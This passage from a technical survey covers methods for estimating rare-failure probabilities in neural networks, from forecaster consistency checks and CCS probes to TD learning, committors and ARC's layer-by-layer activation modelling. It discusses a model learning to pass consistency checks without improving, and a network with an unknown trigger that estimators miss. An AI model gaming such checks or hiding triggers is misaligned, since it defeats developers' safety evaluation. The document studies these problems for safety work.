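Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They compared language models available in 2024, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. Models that violated the conditional rule more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. They note that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They also excluded forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time.

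If consistency caused accuracy, enforcing it should improve the forecasts. To test this, the researchers built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones. It then computes the coherent answers that a trader would use to profit from the inconsistency, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The system can repeat the process on its corrected answers. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question in one round and cost about $2,500 per question at four rounds, so they tried only a few combinations. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds, with lower numbers being better in every column.

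| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule | Average violation over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase (same question, new wording) | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule nearly eliminated violations of it but made the forecasts less accurate and increased the average violation over all ten checks. Enforcing the other two rules brought small gains. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method did not reliably improve accuracy.

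This result is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which covers the total penalty for a question and its negation, while the Brier scores in the table are for the original questions. For the negation rule, the correction averages the model's direct answer with the answer implied by the negated question, on the log-odds scale. If the model is worse at negated questions, this averaging will make its direct answers worse, just as the poor estimate for "not A" worsened the estimate for A in the examples above. The paraphrase rule averages two attempts at the same question, which would tend to cancel random errors and may be why accuracy improved slightly.

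Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on these checks could learn to pass them without becoming a better forecaster. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. They expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. This expectation is less reassuring for rare events, because a model that gives zero probability to every rare event and all its parts can satisfy all ten rules.

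The experiments also show little about small probabilities. A Brier score of 0.185 is only moderately better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, and the score hardly depends on whether the forecaster gives a rare event 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. The researchers note that some language-model forecasters give at most three digits for probabilities near 0 or 1. Their threshold is also coarse. If an estimator gives 0.01 for A and 0.999999 for "not A", the second answer implies a probability of 10⁻⁶ for A, which is 10,000 times smaller than the first, but V is just under 0.01 and the pair passes.

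### Looking for probabilities inside the network

A model's stated answers might be less reliable than the information it holds internally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract that information using the negation rule alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It runs the language model on both texts and records the internal values at the last word. It then subtracts the average for each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't themselves separate the texts. Finally, it trains a probe, a simple linear function of those values, to output the probability that each text is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

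(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises violations of the negation rule. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input would satisfy this term, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero.

On ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the method needs more information to determine which outputs mean "yes" and which mean "no". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one, although they also describe a way to choose without labels.

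The confidence term suits questions with settled answers, such as whether a film review is positive, because the right probability is then 0 or 1, but it is wrong for real uncertainty. If the probe gives an event probability q and its negation 1 − q, the consistency term is zero and the confidence term is the square of the smaller number. For an event with a true probability of 0.3, the correct answer has a loss of 0.09 and an answer of 0 has a loss of zero. For a true probability of 10⁻⁶, the corresponding losses are 10⁻¹² and zero. So the term that prevents the probe from always answering 0.5 also pushes the probability of every rare event to zero. Because the loss is symmetric in p⁺ and p⁻, it is also the same for answers of 10⁻⁶ and 0.999999.

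*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss doesn't identify knowledge even for settled questions. Any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question can minimise the loss, even one that assigns 1 when the question's text has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. If we drop the confidence term to estimate real probabilities, the problem gets worse, because h can then take any value between 0 and 1.

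The proof shows that such probes can exist, but training might still favour the true answers. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, prompts about film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. With the extra words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many probes identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

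A model further trained to follow instructions was less affected than others by the random words, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. But they also found that principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and uses no consistency rule, gave similar answers to contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the consistency term contributed little and that the probes mostly found whichever feature was most prominent. An estimator of failure rates could go wrong in the same way, by learning some other coherent quantity that is easier to read from the network, such as the failure rate of a more familiar system.

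Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, developed a separate method that targets probabilities instead of yes-no answers and has no term rewarding confidence. They gave Gemma-2-9b-instruct, a small open-weight model, 1,728 questions about dice, along with their negations, and recorded the model's internal values. They then trained a network to compress the values for each question into ten numbers and reconstruct the originals from them. Reversing the sign of the first number also had to make the ten numbers reconstruct the values for the negated question. They interpreted the first number as the event's log odds, because reversing the sign of log odds turns p into 1 − p.

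On 480 new questions, the probabilities from this method violated the negation rule by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.137 for the model's stated answers. Accuracy did not improve. The mean squared error was 0.101, compared with 0.093 for the stated answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing each pair of stated answers by its sum reduced their average violation to 0.002, with a mean squared error of 0.101. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that coherent probabilities can be inaccurate, as when someone gives a fair coin a 10% chance of heads and a 90% chance of tails.

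A mean squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3, so these results concern probabilities in the middle of the range. Dice can produce very rare events (eight ten-sided dice all show 1 with a probability of 10⁻⁸), but squared error hardly depends on whether an estimator gets them right. The method also favours moderate answers, because it penalises log odds for being far from zero, the value for a probability of 0.5. A one-in-a-million event has log odds of −13.8, which is nearly 14 standard deviations from the method's expected value of zero, before the rescaling that Zhu and colleagues apply in their experiments.

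### Training a model to agree with itself

Other methods reward agreement among a model's own answers, without using explicit rules of probability. One is internal coherence maximisation, in which a language model labels a set of questions so that each label is predictable from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a version for large datasets:

1. The pretrained model labels every question, and the algorithm changes labels that contradict each other.
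2. The algorithm splits the questions into groups, keeping logically related questions together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, uses that copy to relabel the group, and again removes contradictions.
4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process from step 2.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched training on true labels because they draw on what the model learned in pretraining. The paper defines coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours across situations, and argues that maximising it works when the pretrained model already approximates the data-generating process well. It therefore calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

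For a rare failure, the pretrained model would already need a good estimate of the tail. Otherwise the method can easily go wrong by labelling every input "safe", because each label is then perfectly predictable from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The joint likelihood of these labels also favours low estimates of the failure probability. A model that gives each input an independent failure probability of 10⁻⁶ assigns a probability of 0.37 to a million "safe" labels, compared with 0.999 at 10⁻⁹ and 1 at 0.

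Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers has a similar effect on ordinary probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 30% of samples, and the event does happen 30% of the time. In a large sample the majority answer is "no", so training rewards only "no". The share of "yes" answers falls towards zero, and a calibrated model becomes overconfident. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, warn that rewards based on majority votes, or on a model's confidence in its own words, risk reinforcing its errors. They instead reward answers to which a separate model assigns high probability. In head-to-head comparisons judged by a language model, the trained models beat the untrained ones 52.5% to 71.4% of the time. These figures measure the quality of written answers, so they don't show whether the models'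 probabilities became more accurate. The accuracy of a tail estimator trained with this reward would depend on how well the separate model represented the tail.

Andrews proposes a training reward that follows the laws of probability more closely by penalising the total amount of incoherence instead of checking a few selected rules. Reviewing earlier work, he finds that training can make language models more coherent. He also mentions a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to add consistency rewards when training forecasters.

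A proper scoring rule can prevent the drift towards overconfidence, even when a model is scored against its own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. A language model generates sequences of flips for a named coin and, separately, states the coin's probability of heads. The consistency score is the logarithm of the probability of the flips under the stated number. This score is proper, so if the model generates heads for a coin 30% of the time, the best answer is 0.3, not 0.

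The right target for an estimator of a network's failure rate is the network's own behaviour. But this kind of training relies on samples of that behaviour, so it has the same trouble with rare events as sampling does. The experiment uses coins with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so it does not test rare events.

Training on real outcomes has the same limit. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a forecaster, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that makes four predictions for each event and gets a logarithmic score once the outcome is known. For numerical stability, the system keeps its probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. The lowest estimate it can give for a one-in-a-million event is therefore 1,000 times too high.

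## Constraints between successive steps, with known end values

The laws of probability relate a rare event to its own parts, but seldom to anything a developer can measure. An exception is a rare event at the end of a step-by-step process. The chance of reaching the rare state from the current state equals the average of that chance one step later. Each such equation covers a single short step, which a developer can observe thousands of times, and the chain of equations ends at states where this chance is known. It is 1 at the rare state and 0 where the attempt has ended without reaching it. Researchers in reinforcement learning and molecular simulation have trained estimators on this constraint for decades, and it is the only case where a theorem guarantees small relative errors for rare events.

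### A walk from 0 to 10

Take a marker that stands on a whole number from 0 to 10. Each move takes it up by 1 with probability 0.2 or down by 1 with probability 0.8, and it stops on reaching 0 or 10. Let u(i) be the probability that it reaches 10 before 0 when it starts at i. For the nine inner states,

u(i) = 0.2 u(i+1) + 0.8 u(i−1),

and the anchors are u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1.

To solve this, write d(i) = u(i+1) − u(i) for the gain from standing one place higher. The equation then becomes 0.2 d(i) = 0.8 d(i−1), so each gain is four times the one below it. The ten gains add up to u(10) − u(0) = 1, which fixes the lowest:

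u(1) = 1/(1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹) = 3/(4¹⁰ − 1) = 1/349,525 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

From state 5 the probability is about 0.001, and from state 9 it is 0.25.

Temporal-difference learning finds these values without being told the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. It keeps an estimate û for every state. After a move from i to j, it shifts the estimate for i a small fraction α of the way towards the estimate for j:

û(i) ← û(i) + α (û(j) − û(i)).

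The target here is another estimate rather than a label, except when a move ends at 0 or 10, where the target is the known value. If all nine inner estimates start at zero, the known value at 10 first raises the estimate for 9, which then raises the estimate for 8, and so on down. If we update all the states together using exact averages, the estimate for state 1 stays at zero for eight rounds. After the ninth, it is 0.2⁹ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of nine moves up in a row.

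The least-squares form of the method skips this slow spread of information:

1. Start the walk many times at each inner state and record one move each time.
2. Put the observed fractions of up and down moves in place of 0.2 and 0.8.
3. Solve the nine equations together, with the two end values fixed.

Suppose the developer records 1,000 moves from each of the nine states. At each state the ratio of down moves to up moves, whose true value is 4, then has a relative error of 1/√(1000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 7.9%. The estimate for state 1 is again 1 divided by a sum of ten terms, but with products of these measured ratios in place of the powers of 4. The ratio measured at state k appears in every term after the first k, and those terms make up a fraction 1 − 4ᵏ⁻¹⁰ of the sum. That is three quarters for state 9, fifteen sixteenths for state 8 and nearly all of it for the rest. The nine errors are independent,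 so their squares add:

0.079² × (0.75² + 0.94² + 0.98² + …) ≈ 0.00625 × 8.4 = 0.0525.

The square root is 0.23, a relative error of about 23%.

Direct simulation starts at 1, lets the walk run until it stops, and counts the arrivals at 10. Reducing the error to 23% takes 1/(0.0525 u(1)) ≈ 6.7 million episodes. At an average of 1.67 moves per episode, that is about 11 million moves, compared with 9,000 for the least-squares method. The gap widens as the event gets rarer. On a walk from 0 to 20, u(1) is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². For the same accuracy, the least-squares method needs about 42,000 moves, and direct simulation needs seven trillion episodes.

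This approach needs less data because it doesn't require observing a complete climb. The data contain about 200 upward moves at each of nine levels, and the equations combine their frequencies. The always-zero estimator also fails here, because outputting 0 at every inner state leaves a residual of 0.2 at state 9, which shows up in about 200 of the 1,000 moves recorded there.

### When the saving is guaranteed

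The walk is simple enough to solve by hand, but *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves a similar result for a much wider class of processes with finitely many states. It shows that errors in the measured step frequencies matter less than standard error analysis for linear equations suggests, because a step with a small probability also has a small sampling error, and a step that never happens has none. The standard analysis allows for the worst case, in which small errors can grow by a factor that increases with the time the process takes to stop, which can be enormous for rare events.

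Their first theorem bounds the relative error directly. When the only reward comes at the end, as it does here, the squared relative error times the number of recorded trajectories is, for large samples, at most the sum over pairs of different states k and l of

S(k,l) / (μ(k) Q(k,l)²).

S(k,l) is the probability of going from k to l in one recorded step, and μ(k) is the share of recordings that start at k. Q(k,l) is the probability of getting from k to l by any route before returning to k or stopping somewhere else. Neither the rarity of the event nor the time to stop appears in the bound. For the walk, Q equals S for neighbouring states, and the bound is 81 × (1/0.2 + 1/0.8) ≈ 506. Dividing this by 9,000 recordings and taking the square root gives a relative error of at most 24%, just above the 23% found by hand.

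The second theorem covers a family of processes in which the number of states n grows and the event may become exponentially rare. It says that the data needed for a fixed relative accuracy grow no faster than n³, on three conditions:

- every state short of the end receives at least some fixed multiple of 1/n of the starting points;
- steps whose probability exceeds some fixed constant are enough, between them, to connect the states;
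- the probability of a long jump falls off very quickly with its length.

To test this, Cheng and Weare simulated a chain of n = 20, 40 or 80 states with three regions where the process lingers. They estimated the probability of reaching one end before the other and the average time to reach either end. With starting points spread evenly and 10n³ recorded moves, the squared relative error grew more slowly than n³ in both cases, while the error of direct simulation grew exponentially.

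They then drew the starting points from the process's own long-run behaviour, as happens when a single long recording is cut up, and the advantage disappeared. The error grew exponentially with n, and at 80 states the method usually had too little data to define an estimate. The same thing happens on the walk from 0 to 10. If a developer uses the 9,000 moves for ordinary episodes that begin at 1, they make up about 5,400 episodes, which should include about 26 visits to state 5 and probably none to state 9. In 98.5% of such data sets no episode reaches 10, and the least-squares estimate is then exactly zero.

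The error also depends on the lag, which is the length of the recorded step. In a 40-state chain that mostly stays in place, a lag of about 30 moves gave the smallest error. A single move provided too little information, while an unlimited lag reduces the method to direct simulation.

The guarantee covers a table with one entry per state that the developer solves exactly, but not a neural network or the simple rule that updates one estimate at a time. Strahan, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain why that rule can be slow in *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation*. Each round of updates shrinks the slowest-fading part of the error by a fraction roughly equal to the lag divided by the average time to stop. If the process takes a million lags to stop on average, a round removes about a millionth of that error. They instead learn several of the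 slowest-fading error patterns at once and solve a small set of linear equations to find the right mixture.

### The same equation for molecules

Chemists call u the committor. For a molecule with two stable shapes, A and B, the committor q(x) is the probability that a molecule in configuration x reaches B before A. It satisfies

q(x) = the average of q at the configuration one lag later,

where a trajectory that enters A or B stays there, q is 0 in A and q is 1 in B. The walk is the case where A is state 0 and B is state 10.

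A molecule has too many configurations to list in a table, so researchers train a neural network to output q. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), a review, sorts the methods into three classes: regression on measured committor values, maximum likelihood on data from transition paths, and variational principles. Measured values come from simulations that run until they enter A or B, so the first class takes as much computation as direct simulation. Training on the equation avoids this. In *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data* (2022), Strahan, Finkel and colleagues penalise the squared residual of the equation at sampled configurations and add a second penalty for wrong values in A and B. Their method assumes that the observed variables evolve in a way that depends only on their present values, but it otherwise requires no knowledge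 of the forces involved.

### Small residuals with large errors

As with the averaging equations for bit strings, small residuals do not guarantee a small error. Adding 10⁻⁴ to each of the nine correct inner values of the walk leaves the residual at zero at states 2 to 8, because both sides of the equation rise by the same amount. Only states 1 and 9, next to the ends, have nonzero residuals. The mean squared residual is below 10⁻⁹, but the estimate for state 1 is 36 times the correct value.

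*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies this weakness in reinforcement learning, where the equation is called the Bellman equation and the quantity to estimate is a total of future rewards. A residual is the difference between two estimates, so errors in the same direction cancel. The paper shows that when rewards lose 1% of their weight at each step, a common setting, the average error can be anywhere from about half to 100 times the average residual.

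Missing data do more damage. Suppose the developer of the walk has unlimited data from eight inner states but none from state 5. Then û(5) can take any value c between 0 and 1, since the other estimates can adjust to it and satisfy all eight remaining equations exactly. The estimate for state 1 becomes 3c/1023, which can be as low as 0 or as high as 0.0029, a thousand times the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the data omit a relevant state that the process can go on to visit, some function has zero residual on all the data and is still wrong there.

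They tested for the effect in simulated robots with deterministic physics. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation to bring them closer. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the later estimate fixed, fits the earlier one to it, and then updates the fixed copy. The table gives their results for a simulated humanoid, with errors as fractions of the average true value. The noisy data come from a controller that chose a random action half the time and had noise added to its other actions.

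| Training data | Residual minimisation: squared residual | Residual minimisation: error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared residual | Fitted Q-evaluation: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the behaviour under evaluation | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| From the noisy controller | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the noisy data, residual minimisation reached a residual almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its error was six times larger. It could lower its loss by changing estimates at states for which it had no data. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do that because it holds the later estimate fixed during the fit, though it then depends on the network's estimates at those states being reasonable. Fujimoto and colleagues did find that lower residuals went with lower errors within a single method trained on data from the behaviour being evaluated. But for a developer of a tail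 estimator, a low training loss isn't evidence that one design is more accurate than another.

### The bias from squaring a sampled residual

Processes with random steps add another difficulty. The equation concerns the average over next states, but each recorded move shows only one. If the developer squares the difference between û(i) and the estimate at the state that happened to follow, the expected result is

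(true residual)² + variance of û at the next state.

Training then also reduces the variance by flattening the estimates, however much data there is. For the walk, with unlimited moves spread evenly over the nine states, the loss is a weighted sum of the squared gains d(i)², with weight 0.8 on the first gain, 1 on each of the eight middle gains and 0.2 on the last. The loss is smallest when the first gain, each middle gain and the last gain are in the proportions 1.25, 1 and 5. This makes û(1) equal to 1.25/(1.25 + 8 + 5), or about 0.088, which is 31,000 times the true value.

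Strahan and colleagues remove the bias by running two independent trajectories from every starting configuration and multiplying their residuals. The expected product is the square of the true residual. In a finite sample the average product can be negative, and they stop training the first time this happens. Their method requires restarting the process from an identical state, which is easy with software but impossible with recorded weather. Temporal-difference learning avoids the bias by treating the later estimate as fixed during each update, so the update can't reduce the loss by flattening that estimate. The least-squares method avoids it by averaging before solving its equations. If a step has few possible outcomes with known probabilities, one can also compute the average exactly.

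Squaring a single difference is harmless if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each step as often as the opposite step, and if the data contain each state, including the end states, as often as it occurs in the long run. The loss over a single time step then has its minimum at the exact committor. Many molecular methods use this variational form. Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner (2025), in *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate*, show that an existing version is not exact at any longer lag, which is where practitioners use it, and they derive a replacement that is exact at every lag. In their tests on benchmark systems, its estimates depended much less on the choice of lag.

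### Absolute and logarithmic residuals

None of these repairs changes the scale on which the loss measures errors. An estimator that is correct from state 5 upwards but outputs 0 at states 1 to 4 leaves residuals of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴, at states 4 and 5. Their squares are about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so training may never correct them if the network has other errors. A loss that compares logarithms gives the false zeros an infinite penalty.

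Evidence from molecular simulation favours matching logarithms. *Committor guided estimates of molecular transition rates* (2024) compares the two kinds of loss on a two-dimensional landscape with two routes between the stable states, where a standard numerical method gives the committor almost exactly. The logarithmic loss produced clearly better estimates of the transition rate, and the paper reports the same for real molecules. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) says that matching logarithms is meant to emphasise the region near one side, where the committor is tiny.

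A logarithmic residual has its own sampling bias. Well away from 0, each step of the walk multiplies or divides u by about 4. The average of the next values is correct, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 4⁻⁰·⁶, or 44%, of the correct value. So the developer has to average the values before taking the logarithm, which requires several samples per state or known step probabilities.

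The "softplus" loss that Strahan and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper is a compromise that works with single samples. It scores the estimate by cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, with the later estimate as the target. The sampled quantity is not squared, so there is no bias to remove. For small probabilities, the penalty for being wrong by a given ratio is proportional to u, compared with u² under squared error. At state 1 of the walk, the penalty for an estimate 36 times too high is about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸.

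### Steering samples towards the rare state

An unbiased loss on the right scale still needs data from the states in between. The variational form makes the shortage plain. On the walk, the long-run weighting gives state 9 only 1/65,536 of the weight of state 1, yet the steepest gains are at the top. Rotskoff, Mitchell and Vanden-Eijnden (2020), in *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events*, use the half-trained network to find the missing region:

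1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into windows, and sort configurations by the network's current estimate of q.
2. Run a separate simulation in each window, with an added force that keeps it there, and let neighbouring windows exchange configurations.
3. Weight the samples to undo the effect of the added forces, take a training step, and redraw the windows.

In a test on a standard two-dimensional landscape, simulations started from 100 configurations in each window reached B about as often as the network predicted. A control network trained on the same total amount of data from one ordinary trajectory made badly wrong predictions. The method also recovered the expected transition path in a problem with 144 dimensions. These checks concern committor values such as 0.1 and 0.2, so they provide little evidence about values near 10⁻⁶.

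Strahan and colleagues divide the space into bins and start new pairs of trajectories in the bins where the average squared residual is largest. Their hardest test was a 75-dimensional model of the winter winds over the Arctic, in which the strong polar vortex takes more than 1,000 days on average to collapse. The network learned the probability of collapse from ten-day trajectories, and its estimates agreed well with a 500,000-day reference simulation. But the 270,000 pairs of ten-day trajectories add up to 5.4 million days, more than ten times the length of the reference. The test shows that short runs are sufficient but leaves open whether they take less computation, although they can all run in parallel. Strahan and colleagues also report that the adaptive scheme works for energy barriers below 10 thermal units. At a barrier of that height, configurations at the top naturally occur about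 e⁻¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, times as often as those at the bottom.

Work from 2026 extends both ideas. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) alternates between training the network and multilevel splitting, which copies the trajectories that have got furthest. The committor is the ideal measure of progress for splitting, so a better network yields more successful trajectories, which then improve the network. To start, the method needs only a description of the two end states. *Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) treats molecules whose velocities matter as well as their positions. It steers the positions towards the transition region, using either an artificial force or the size of the residual, and reuses each position with many new velocities because positions take much more computation to sample.

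Choosing samples by the size of the residual can concentrate them in the wrong states for a tail estimate. Absolute residuals are largest where q changes fastest, which on the walk is at the top. However, states 1 to 7 contributed about equally to the 23% error, and state 9 contributed least. The chance of reaching the top from the bottom depends on every level in between, so a developer who cares about ratios should spread the samples evenly over the logarithm of q.

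Knowing the step probabilities helps even more than choosing the starting points. Importance sampling can swap the walk's two probabilities, so that the marker moves up with probability 0.8 and reaches 10 from 1 in three quarters of episodes. Each arrival is weighted by 4⁻⁹, because the swap made its path 4⁹ times more likely. Multiplying the two gives 0.75 × 4⁻⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, the correct probability for the original walk.

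| Method | Moves for a relative error of about 23% | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation from state 1 | 11 million | The ability to run the walk |
| Least-squares temporal differences | 9,000 | The ability to start at every inner state |
| Importance sampling | About 76, in seven episodes | The step probabilities and a good substitute for them |

### A network with an unknown trigger

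Suppose the process is writing an input one token at a time, and the rare state is an input that makes a neural network misbehave. Each token is then a short step, and a developer can stop after any token and generate as many continuations from there as needed. If a language model writes the inputs, it also gives the probability of every possible next token, so the double-sampling bias can be avoided.

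The end values are only partly available. Running the network on a finished input shows whether it misbehaves, so the developer will recognise a trigger if they reach one. But in the walk we knew the target was 10 before collecting any data, and a chemist knows both shapes of the molecule. A developer who knows of no trigger has no end point with the value 1 from which to pass values backwards, so the always-zero estimator again fits all the data.

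Starting near the rare state is even harder. The counterpart of state 9 is a partial input one or two tokens short of a trigger, and a red team that could write one would have almost found the trigger. Using the estimator's own output to guide the search doesn't help at first, because its estimates are zero for all partial inputs. Starting nearby is easier for a failure that developers have already seen, since they can truncate the input that caused it and explore from there.

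The number of states is also a problem, because the n³ guarantee is useful for a chain of 80 states, but texts of 100 tokens have far too many possible beginnings for it to help. The walk saves data because every climb passes through the same nine states, so moves from one episode contribute to the estimates for all the others. Texts don't merge in this way if each different beginning is its own state, as in the bit-by-bit recursion for strings, because only one route leads to each beginning. Solving the least-squares equations on complete texts then gives exactly the fraction of texts that triggered the failure, which is the same answer as direct sampling.

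The estimator gains nothing unless it groups different beginnings that have the same prospects, for example by what the network has computed from them so far. A neural estimator does this implicitly and can group them wrongly. Suppose that on one episode in 10,000 the walk carries a hidden flag that makes it move up with probability 0.8 throughout. The true chance of reaching 10 from 1 is then about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who doesn't know about the flag places the walk at each state and records one move, with the flag drawn afresh at each start. The measured fraction of up moves is 0.20006, and the equations give 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 27 times too low. The residual is zero, so it doesn't reveal the error.

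Longer lags can reveal such a flag. Under the one-step equations, the walk would climb from 1 to 10 in nine straight moves about once in two million attempts, but it actually does so about once in 72,000. The developer would have to run tens of thousands of nine-move attempts to expect to see one such climb.

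## Comparing estimates across layers and decompositions of a network

Equations between successive steps carry known values backwards from the rare state, so they help little when nobody knows a trigger. A neural network also works in steps, but the known information is at the start. The developer chooses the input distribution D, and the weights specify exactly what each layer does to it. An estimator can start from D, describe the distribution of the network's internal values (its activations) after each layer, and use its description of the output to estimate the probability of the rare event. Each description should match the result of applying that layer to the previous description, and measuring the mismatch requires no labels. However, real activations are too complicated to describe exactly, and a description that fits well overall can be badly wrong in the tail.

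### Layer-by-layer activation modelling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the network M and the detector C as one larger network, made of steps f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁, whose final output is 0 or 1. Its method works as follows:

1. For each layer, choose a family of distributions simple enough to compute with.
2. Let P₀, the model of the input, be D.
3. Push the model Pᵢ through the step fᵢ, and let Pᵢ₊₁ be the member of the next family closest to the result.
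4. Repeat until the output. The estimate of p is the probability that Pₙ gives to 1.

The usual measure of how close two distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a model B from a distribution A is the average, over values drawn from A, of the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

If the mismatch is zero at every layer, the estimate is exact, because P₀ is the true input distribution, so P₁ is the true distribution after the first layer, and so on to the output. These constraints have only one solution, unlike the laws of probability alone, but a simple family of distributions rarely contains it.

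If the developer replaces D with a list of a million sampled inputs, and the distribution at each layer with the list of activations those inputs produce, the mismatch between layers is always zero. The estimate is then the fraction of the sampled inputs that trigger the detector, which is ordinary sampling. To improve on sampling, a model has to give some probability to activations that nobody has observed.

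### Gaussian moment matching

A Gaussian does this, and is fully described by a mean vector and a covariance matrix. The closest Gaussian to a given distribution is the one with the same mean and covariance, so fitting a layer means calculating its mean and covariance.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden layer applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to each input. The output layer adds the two results to give s, and the detector flags any s above 6. Moment matching gives these values:

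| Quantity | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each input | 0 | 1 |
| Each ReLU output | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| The sum s | 0.798 | 0.682 |

A Gaussian with the moments in the last row has a standard deviation of 0.826. The threshold of 6 is 6.3 standard deviations above its mean, so the estimate is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

s almost never exceeds 6 unless both inputs are positive, and then s = x₁ + x₂. That sum has a standard deviation of 1.414, so 6 is only 4.24 standard deviations above its mean, and the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is about 75,000 times too low. ReLU sets half of each input's values to 0, which reduces the variance but leaves the upper tail as wide as before. The fitted Gaussian matches the reduced variance, so it underestimates the upper tail. It also gives s a 5.8% chance of being below −0.5, although s can't be negative.

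(Strictly, the divergence in this example is infinite, because each ReLU outputs exactly 0 half the time and a Gaussian gives any single value probability zero. The part of it that depends on the choice of Gaussian is finite, and matching the moments minimises that part.)

ARC also describes how to use such estimates in training. The developer looks for the Gaussian distribution of inputs with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then trains M to lower that estimate. This resembles adversarial training, but the developer searches for a dangerous region of inputs instead of a single dangerous input.

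### Independent linear features

A more flexible family comes from interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers normally train it on samples, so if no sample is catastrophic, it may never learn the features that lead to catastrophe. In *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson show how to fit a related model without samples. They describe each layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a random strength, plus Gaussian noise, and assume the strengths are independent.

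To score this model directly, one would have to add up, for each activation vector x, every combination of strengths z that could have produced it. A variational autoencoder avoids this by adding an encoder, Q, which takes x and guesses the distribution of z. For any encoder,

−log P(x) ≤ KL(Q(z|x) ‖ P(z)) − the average of log P(x|z) over z drawn from Q.

The left side is the surprisal of x under the model. On the right, the first term is the divergence of the model's prior distribution of strengths from the encoder's estimate, and the second is the surprisal that remains once the strengths are known. The two sides are equal when the encoder's estimate is exactly right. Averaging the right side over the activations predicted by the previous layer's model gives a loss that limits the mismatch between the layers. Training adjusts both the features and the encoder to reduce this loss.

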